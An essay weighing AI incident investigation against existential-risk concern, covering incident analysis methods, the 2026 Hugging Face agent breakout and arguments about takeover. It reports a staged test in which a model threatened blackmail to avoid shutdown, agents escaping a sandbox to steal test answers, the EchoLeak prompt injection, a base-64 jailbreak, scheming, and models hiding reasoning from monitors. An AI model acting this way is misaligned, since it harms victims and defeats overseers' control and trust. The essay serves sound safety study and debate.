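# AI incidents and AI existential risk: which deserves urgent concern

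## What the disagreement is about

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. These harms range from a bad medical recommendation to human extinction, and people in the field disagree about which to work on first. When a company's model misbehaves, its safety team has to decide whether to spend the next month finding out why or preparing for a failure by a later, stronger model that nobody would survive to investigate. A minister with a small technical office faces the same choice with public money. People who put recent failures first say that engineers can investigate such a failure and fix its cause, while a warning about extinction gives them little to work on. Their opponents reply that a failure that causes extinction may look nothing like the smaller ones, and that a run of successful fixes could make everyone too confident.

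### Terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, testing or use caused harm or broke limits that people had set for it. For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It is also an incident when a model gets out of a sealed test environment, even if nobody is hurt. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Uber crash would have been a near miss if the car had stopped a metre short of the woman. Collections of incidents often include both. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had over 1,000 cases in which systems "caused or nearly caused harm".

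The *root cause* of an incident is the underlying cause whose removal would have prevented it. A contributing cause made the incident more likely or worse. The two can be hard to separate, partly because the choice of root cause depends on how far back an investigator traces the causes. In the Uber crash, the car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board's formal statement of probable cause put the distracted operator first and listed the company's failings as contributing. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, instead read the board's findings as placing the cause in the company's "inadequate safety culture".

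An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or a browser. It might plan a trip, compare fares and buy the tickets. *Misalignment* occurs when a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, describes staged tests at the AI company Anthropic in which a model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In an example from Brookings, developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race.

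A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, such as a note that the grader checks only the last line of a file. *Safeguards* are protections around a model, such as monitoring, isolation from the internet, and filters that block requests for malicious code.

A *replay* is an experiment that recreates an incident's conditions, often with one detail changed, to see what a model does. For example, researchers might rerun a hacking task and this time tell the model that the target is a real company. *Evaluation awareness*, which means that a model recognises or suspects it is being tested, complicates replays. A model that notices that a company's name is invented may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

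*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by AI systems that people could never reverse. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from catastrophic risk, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. The Black Death, for example, killed a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie call for preventing existential catastrophes because nobody can learn from the mistake after one happens.

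A *general argument for existential risk* is based on what advanced AI is expected to be like, not on any particular event. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual form. As systems become more capable, they gain agency, roughly the ability to pursue long-term goals without human supervision. Their goals are then likely to conflict with human flourishing, in part because resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would all have reason to gather them.

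A *warning shot* is an event caused by AI that falls short of catastrophe but greatly increases concern about one. An example would be an AI employee that embezzles a large sum and hides the theft. People disagree about how much the event must increase concern. A contributor to the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* pointed out that if it has to convince half of all sceptics, COVID-19 probably doesn't count as a warning shot for extinction by pandemic. Others require much less. *Preparing for a warning shot* counts odd and deceptive behaviour in experiments as "proto-warning shots", and the 2026 essay *Warning shots* calls that year's Hugging Face incident a "less harmful" warning shot.

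### Three claims that people run together

The dispute contains at least three claims, and people who seem to be on the same side often hold different ones.

The engineering claim is that incidents are more useful than general arguments to people who build and repair systems. Someone investigating a real failure can read records, inspect the system and try a fix. The resemblance claim is that people can learn about catastrophic incidents from small ones, because similar causes would produce both. The attention claim is that one concern takes attention from another. Some people say that talk of extinction draws attention from discrimination and fraud, while others say that a stream of minor scandals draws attention from extinction.

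A security engineer can accept the engineering claim and reject the resemblance claim. The engineer might close every hole that an escaped agent used and still doubt that they had learned much about a model clever enough to conceal its plans. Someone else can consistently hold the reverse view, that an incident is a fair sample of the coming danger and that nobody knows how to fix what it exposed. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting AI development, comes close to saying that nobody would know how to fix the problem. It contrasts NASA's engineers, who could work out exactly what had gone wrong after the Apollo 1 fire killed the crew and adjust, with people facing an AI that behaves in ways no one predicted.

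Brookings combined the attention claim with a cautious form of the resemblance claim. It advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on "more urgent AI risks" because resources were limited, and thought that work on today's misalignment might yield clues to the distant, existential kind. But the advice also depended heavily on the premise that generally intelligent AI was remote, which events since July 2025 have made outdated, so anyone who wants to keep the conclusion now needs another reason for it.

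Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose the attention claim, or at least oppose building institutions around it. They want a single field to cover both social and catastrophic harms, with each project judged on its merits.

One problem with the attention claim is that "attention" can mean a safety team's working hours or a citizen's worry. A safety team's hours are limited, so time spent on last month's failure is unavailable for other work, unless the same work addresses both incidents and existential risk, as the resemblance claim would imply. A citizen's worry may not be limited in that way. Someone who reads about a chatbot that harmed a teenager could become more worried about extinction, less worried, or neither, and only evidence can show which.

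Each claim therefore needs different evidence. The engineering claim depends on whether investigations in aviation, in other fields and now in AI led to repairs that worked. The resemblance claim depends on whether minor and major accidents in other industries shared causes, and on whether a model's behaviour in replays persists when the stakes or the model change. Incident counts are weaker evidence for or against resemblance, because they are a poor guide to how bad the next event could be. Surveys test the attention claim as it applies to the public. The claim matters most in practice for companies and governments, and it can be tested there by what they did after incidents and after general warnings.

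### From a cleaning robot to the extinction statement

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. Six researchers thought this unhelpful. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that such extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and offered five problems that were ready for experiment. They sorted the problems by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot:

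- Side effects: the designer rewards only cleaning, so the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker.
- Reward hacking: the designer rewards an absence of visible mess, so the robot switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the designer knows what good work is but cannot check it often enough, and the robot has to guess which stray objects are rubbish.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
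- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues chose practical problems partly because they expected the same challenges to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and took on larger roles in society.

The robot was fictional. Raji and Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, looked for real cases of three of the five problems. Besides the Uber crash, they examined a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but the safety board named overreliance on automation as a key cause because the car did not check reliably that the driver was engaged. For side effects, they chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records and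 ended in a lawsuit. A company can go ahead with such a project knowing whom it will expose, unlike a robot that may not be programmed to take a vase into account.

Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment because of a trial with four lung-cancer patients, four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations. The project closed before physicians trusted the system with actual patients.

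Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever blame a technical malfunction alone, and that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against real events. But they picked cases to match the problems on the 2016 list, so their method supports only the narrower conclusion that the list leaves out organisations and users. It doesn't show how often those factors are the ones that matter. Dobbe continued this criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

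By then the argument had also become public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, as did the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who was first author on the 2016 paper. His endorsement need not contradict the paper, since a scenario can be a poor starting point for an experiment and still describe a real danger.

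According to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, two groups pushed back against warnings of catastrophic AI risk. Researchers on ethics and bias asked why speculative dangers were getting the attention that present harms deserved. Technology enthusiasts called the catastrophic risks fantasies and wanted faster progress. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted "at least three extremes" in the debate, and Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, also identified three. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, called it a caricature to sort everyone into "ethics" and "alignment".

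The debate has left behind a misleading use of "abstract" to mean unsupported and "concrete" to mean minor. The general argument for existential risk draws on observed cases of systems that learned the wrong goal. People have also correctly identified large dangers through abstract reasoning before. *Warning shots* points out that governments seem to have understood how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had detonated one. But they could rely on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparably tested theory of how advanced AI will behave. Among the concrete incidents, two of the cases that Raji and Dobbe examined killed people.

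### The camps in autumn 2026

One camp wants to stop or pause the development of the most powerful systems. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about AI safety around 2001. Its members do not agree that smaller disasters will help their cause. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls the hope that a disaster will win over the public a fantasy, and *Warning shots* argues that a single incident could kill everyone without a smaller one happening first. Some campaigners take the general argument directly to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel.

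Another camp shares much of the fear but helps to build the systems anyway. As Justen describes its reasoning, only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, push its rivals into better commitments and raise the alarm when warning signs appear. Anthropic is the standard example, and many in the first camp consider it hypocritical. Such a company also holds the records of its own models' failures, so it is indispensable to investigating them but has a stake in the findings.

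Researchers on ethics and bias, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, focus on the harms AI is doing now. Justen sees them as part of a broader left-leaning coalition against AI, whose newer complaints are about energy use and copyright. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) criticizes the left for largely refusing to engage with what the technology might become.

The "normal technology" position takes its name from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that the speed of human and organisational change would limit its effects. The label therefore misleads people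 who take it to mean that little will happen. They want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment as one part. They group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both treat model capability as what decides the outcome.

Accelerationists, who want faster development and little regulation, see most of this as an obstacle. In Washington, their case overlaps with the argument that the United States must beat China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that racing an adversary is incompatible with slowing down alongside it, and that many of the leading players want to believe in both policies.

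Many people fit none of these descriptions. The resignations and warnings of September 2026 reached a public that often found AI unimpressive to use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, described the technology as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Two days later, in *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, dismissed the science-fiction scenarios then in the newspapers as "primarily a vessel for fear" and no help in making policy. But he also accepted that AI systems were already breaking out of their containers. He had predicted in 2024 that failed alignment was more likely to cause catastrophe than a malignant machine, and he thought this prediction was in some sense coming true.

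## The argument for working from incidents

The engineering claim, that incidents are more useful than general warnings to people who build and repair AI systems, depends on four premises:

1. A real failure supplies detail that nobody would have invented.
2. Engineers can reproduce the failure under controlled conditions.
3. They can test a repair against the reproduced failure.
4. What they learn carries over to later systems.

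The last premise is a modest form of the resemblance claim, and without it the argument has no bearing on existential risk.

In discussions of warning shots, an accident matters because it frightens voters and ministers into acting. People who argue for working from incidents often consider that a side benefit, and think accidents are useful mainly because researchers can study what went wrong. Air-crash investigators would need the wreckage even if every politician already wanted safe planes. Some go further and conclude that pausing AI development until it is safe could not work, because researchers learn too little without systems in real use. That doesn't quite follow, since developers could stop training stronger models and keep investigating the ones they have.

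The premise about detail is well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

A second case comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. In the online discussion of it, one reader wrote that people had long predicted that capable agents would pursue a dull goal resourcefully and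 deceptively. But the reader had not predicted the reasoning the agents wrote, or that some agents would recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets into the collective effort. Those details are more useful than the general prediction to an engineer who designs monitoring. The recruiting, for example, is a reason to watch the messages between agents as well as each agent's own work.

### How investigators diagnose a failure

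*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to AI agents. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts those causes into three groups.

System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and are flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

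| Cause | Example from Ezell and colleagues | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | A change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | A limit on database requests sometimes keeps a customer-support agent from seeing order histories, so it gives generic advice | The user's prompts, outside text the agent read, details of each tool and its errors |
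| Cognitive error | A coding assistant overlooks part of the existing code and plans to build a duplicate | Chain of thought, responses and actions |

The chain of thought and the record of actions also help with the other two groups. The logs contain little else about cognitive errors, so without these records an investigator can say what the agent did but can hardly explain why. Even with them, the explanation is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. To rerun the incident, investigators also need access to the exact version of the model and its settings.

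Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the hole and Microsoft fixed it.

The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped confidential data from leaving. There is no public account of how that scaffolding worked. The contextual factor was an attacker's message in an inbox that Copilot could read, though outsiders know little about which wordings would have worked. Ezell and colleagues could only suggest two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and followed them anyway.

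The difference affects which repair would work. If the model could not identify the source of the instructions, engineers could mark outside text more clearly. If it identified the source and complied anyway, clearer marking would do little, and engineers would have to change how the model responds to such commands. An investigator would need the logs of a successful attack and the model's chain of thought to tell which happened. Judging Microsoft's fix would also require documentation of Copilot's defences before and after it. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether the fix removed the cause.

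The records may also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A company that discovers a problem after two months may not have the records it needs to reproduce it.

### What an outside investigation should answer

The agents that hacked Hugging Face were competent, and the puzzle is less how they erred than why they did it at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, responded on 28 July 2026 with a proposal for investigating such cases, which appears among METR's *Updates* under the title *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. As reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants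 AI companies to log incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. They would try to answer these questions:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agents take active steps to deceive people, and did copies of a model collude?
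- Would they have done something more severe in different circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the root causes?

Outside investigators would need a lot of access to answer these questions. METR's list includes running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. Investigators would also use AI classifiers to find how often similar episodes occurred in the training data. For the most thorough work, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the data and see how it behaves. All this could take weeks or months, so METR would accept a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts sooner.

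The question about more severe behaviour matters most for existential risk. A transcript can't settle it, because it records only the circumstances that occurred, so investigators need to replay the incident. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how varying the conditions can separate possible causes. Suppose a model deletes messages that suggest restricting it. If it stops once researchers add clearer instructions, ambiguous instructions are a reasonable explanation. If it deletes more of them when its goals conflict with its operators' goals, misalignment is more likely. A developer would fix the first problem by writing better instructions, but might have to retrain the model to fix the second.

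### The complaint about general warnings

People who want to work from incidents often add that general warnings give engineers nothing to test or repair and give policymakers no usable probability. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a large part of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of them are university researchers, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

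Richards and colleagues used manipulation as an example. They wrote that predicting how a superintelligent system might manipulate people could be intellectually interesting but would not yield concrete mitigations or regulatory steps. Studying scams that already use AI does yield them, since institutions can train people and build software to counter these scams, as they did with phishing. Richards and colleagues also expected plenty of warning before any extinction. An AI system that could do without people would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and each major step towards these would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

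They compared the demand to make extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. By that reasoning, extinction would come before every other problem, regardless of the evidence for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A car insurer can get a probability by counting past crashes, but extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to use instead. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a figure such as 10% reflects little more than how worried somebody is.

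The two objections are hard to reconcile. The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if extinction is very improbable, and Richards and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely". But someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability has no basis for assuming that it is tiny. A one-in-ten chance would justify large precautions without any appeal to infinity.

General warnings can also lead to tests. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, turned the general concerns of its day into problems that could be studied by experiment. The complaint about repairs is better founded, because an engineer who has only a general argument can design a safeguard and attack it in tests, but has no actual failure to check it against.

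Kapoor and colleagues take an intermediate position. They classify responses to AI by how seriously people take the technology and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and professional norms. People who take only the technology seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Those who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. The "missing quadrant" is the position of the few people who take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues are starting a research organisation, STABL, to work from it.

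For Kapoor and colleagues, a general warning suggests things to measure before any incident happens. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI will automate AI research. They take this possibility seriously, so they have begun to test whether agents can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. The rejections are weak evidence of what next year's agents will do, but repeated tests would show whether agents' abilities are changing, which a general argument can't show.

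They also look for repairs outside the model and emphasize resilience, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and repairing one company's model would leave society exposed to the others. The weakness of this approach is that few institutions can adapt as fast as the agents acted against Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

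### Where investigations go wrong

An investigator already knows the outcome, which makes some causes look more obvious than they were. A developer changes many things between versions, and someone looking back can nearly always find one that seems to explain the failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes which had "looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI had all the records and was still unsure of the cause.

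The best protection against a wrong diagnosis is to test a prediction based on it. If a certain batch of training data caused the behaviour, a model trained without that data should behave better, and researchers can check whether it does. METR's ablation tests serve this purpose. Until somebody runs such a test, a diagnosis is a hypothesis, and Ezell and colleagues describe their framework's results only as hypotheses.

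Investigators also depend on the company whose model failed. The Hugging Face investigation is a useful test because METR had published its list of questions a month earlier. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises and concentrated on one week of activity. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but the company could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

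Readers of *Brief independent investigation* objected to its scope. One pointed out that OpenAI had limited the team to seven questions, which left out two topics on METR's list: how and why the behaviour arose, and what else the agents would have been willing to do. The team also could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution in one way, but it meant that the investigators could not reproduce the failure with the main model that had caused it. Other readers noted in OpenAI's favour that it had invited the team back twice when the first data was insufficient.

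The terms are similar elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. But a reviewer who hopes to be invited back might soften a sentence, perhaps without realizing it, and a reader could not tell.

Closer access would solve part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers this kind of access in October 2026.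 Evaluators inside a company see more, but they still need the company's permission. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to evaluate systemic failures itself. Investigators with legal power to demand records would not need permission, although Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to use the records.

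Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a repair that works in only one case. Ezell and colleagues mention AI systems that refused a malicious request in ordinary text but complied when the user encoded it in base-64, a standard way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. A team that had tested its repair only on the original wording would have reported success. They also describe two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle. The harms were similar, but one accident involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database might group the two accidents together even though a fix for one would not prevent the other.

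Some repairs are worse than narrow because they hide the problem. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that when developers strongly penalise a model for reasoning about reward hacking in its chain of thought, the model can begin to hide the behaviour. Anyone who read only the reasoning in a replay might then conclude that the repair had worked, and engineers would have lost the record they rely on for the next diagnosis. It is safer to test a repair on variants its designers have not seen, and to check what the model does as well as what it writes.

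### The conditions the argument needs

These weaknesses are reasons to investigate better, and most of them have known remedies. The argument also depends on conditions that no investigator controls.

Working from incidents requires somebody to notice the failure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents attacked another company, because outsiders would not otherwise have learned of the failures inside OpenAI. That is hard to prove, but outside engineers do learn only from incidents that reached a victim or that a company chose to disclose, and these may differ from the rest. The same problem affects the checkpoints that Richards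 and colleagues describe, which help only if people notice them in time.

People also have to survive the failure with enough control left to act on what they learn. Every incident so far has met this condition, but an existential catastrophe by definition would not. Engineers can therefore prepare for one only by studying smaller failures.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the last condition, that the failure is like the next one. The two do not have to be exactly alike. A repair for the Hugging Face agents could help with a much stronger model if the same kind of training had produced the same tendency in both, and if the stronger model could not get around the repair. Engineers can check part of this by trying a repair on each new model, but they cannot test models that nobody has built yet. People who put existential risk first expect those models' failures to be unlike the earlier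 ones.

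## The argument that small incidents mislead about the largest risks

Four arguments support the view that small incidents teach people little about existential risk, or teach them the wrong things. Someone can accept one without accepting the rest, and some are much easier to answer than others.

### No second try

Scientists can usually make many mistakes before they find a method that works. For the first decades of neural networks, researchers mostly built them with the sigmoid, a mathematical function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. They took decades to settle on a better function, ReLU, even though it only replaces negative numbers with zero. Nobody died during the delay, but Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, used this history to explain the danger of the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI system that could kill everyone. He expects them to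 make that attempt with methods as flawed as the sigmoid, and if it fails, nobody will be left to find better ones.

The fullest statement of the argument is *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They divide AI development into a period called Before, when AI systems cannot kill everyone or resist correction, and a period called After, when they can. Developers can run as many tests as they like in the first period, but alignment, the match between a system's goals and its developers' intentions, has to hold in the second.

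Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. A trial period as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat Bob up and Bob could not order the army to intimidate parliament. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance of seizing power, but this would test only systems that are easy to fool. They could also study the AI's internal states, but to apply the results to a smarter successor, they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow, and they could not test that theory in advance either.

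Another of their examples is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions but fails at speeds close to that of light. Before Einstein, the warning signs were small, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. If aliens had promised humanity great wealth for an interstellar delivery and threatened destruction if it failed, a regulator who refused because of that error would have been right, even though the refusal would have looked absurd. The example also slightly supports the other side, because astronomers found the error by keeping careful records of small misses, much as incident investigators do.

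Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but said that people can still learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Boaz Barak developed a similar reply in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He works on alignment at OpenAI, which has an interest in the conclusion that development can continue. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. An AI might do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then manage a team of other AIs. Engineers would only have to carry methods from each model to the next, never straight from a chatbot to a superintelligence. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this to real models, arguing that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to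 work on GPT-5.4 as long as those that aligned GPT-5.2 do.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual change does not remove the gap, because however small the steps, one of them leads from failures people can study to the point where "failure kills the observer". Barak's reply also depends on the steps being small. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two ways this could go wrong: a safety technique may work only up to some level of capability, or capability may jump too suddenly for the technique to keep up. Engineers also need time between steps. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* told Barak that progress would probably be fairly continuous but very fast, too fast for anyone to catch an AI taking over its company's data centre before a later AI succeeded.

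Another commenter on Barak's review pointed out a further problem with the stepwise picture. If every new generation of AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, each one is a critical try, and past successes do not make up for a single failure. If alignment had, for illustration, a 95% chance of working in each generation, the chance of getting through ten generations would be only about 60%. Engineers would have to improve their methods faster than the systems became harder to align.

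Still, the argument shows only that nobody can run the decisive test in advance, not that the earlier results will fail to carry over. One person arguing with Yudkowsky noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting can differ in ways that don't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that a real chance of taking power would change how an AI behaves, and the reason they give is that a capable system would hide.

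### Failures that a capable system would avoid

AI incidents may mislead people about the largest risks, just as a bank that studied only the embezzlers it had caught would underestimate embezzlers. An AI with aims of its own might be able to steal money or sabotage a laboratory, but people would then shut it down or watch it more closely. If it could foresee this, it would behave well until people could no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." The failures that people see would therefore come from systems too weak or too careless to hide.

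One of Barak's commenters imagined an AI that estimates its own chance of taking over and will act once the estimate reaches 23%. The estimate rises by one percentage point a day, so the AI does nothing wrong for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it made its attempt on day 18. If the attempt failed, the company could study it, but it would have taken an 18% risk of a takeover. The company would still have to work out how to stop the AI from trying again when its chances were better.

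Another commenter suggested that a model able to do moderate harm could instead pass its goals on to later models. Companies use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a model that knew this might influence its successors through the data without doing anything alarming.

Barak finds it unlikely that AI systems would hide this well. They would have to be perfect at concealment while still making mistakes at everything else. Many copies of many models from several companies would also have to agree to give up what each could gain now so that some later system could take over. If, for illustration, each misaligned system has a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that a hundred of them all stay hidden is 37%, and for five hundred it is below 1%. This assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model may share the same caution as well as the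 same flaws.

*Preparing for a warning shot* adds two reasons to expect early failures. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expected to lose its current goals would have a reason to act before it was ready. Models are also much better at some things than at others, so one that excels at hacking may badly misjudge how people will respond.

The events of 2026 fit Barak's forecast of growing failures fairly well. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) themselves report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, that the big waves of online activity came in June, and that the agents were hacking other companies by July. The failures were not limited to weak systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a "highly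 capable, internal-only research model".

But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which is different from concealing a plan to take power. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a "rogue" one that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The attack is good evidence that capable systems fail visibly when they pursue a narrow goal too hard, but much weaker evidence about systems that have long-term aims and a reason to wait before acting on them.

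Barak had cited a study of scheming, in which models covertly pursue their own aims, as evidence that researchers can observe the tendency early. One of his co-authors on that study was less confident. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and companies have commercial reasons to train away any misbehaviour they catch. The co-author therefore expected *observed* misbehaviour to fall towards zero whether or not anyone had fixed its cause, and expected people to mistake the decline for progress.

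If that is right, a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, though the incidents that do occur are still a reason to worry. Engineers can learn from each failure they find, as long as they don't assume it is typical.

### Learning the wrong lesson

People will interpret even a dramatic failure in light of the views they already have about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick. Both replies could be partly true, which would make them hard to rebut, and both would lead to more powerful AI.

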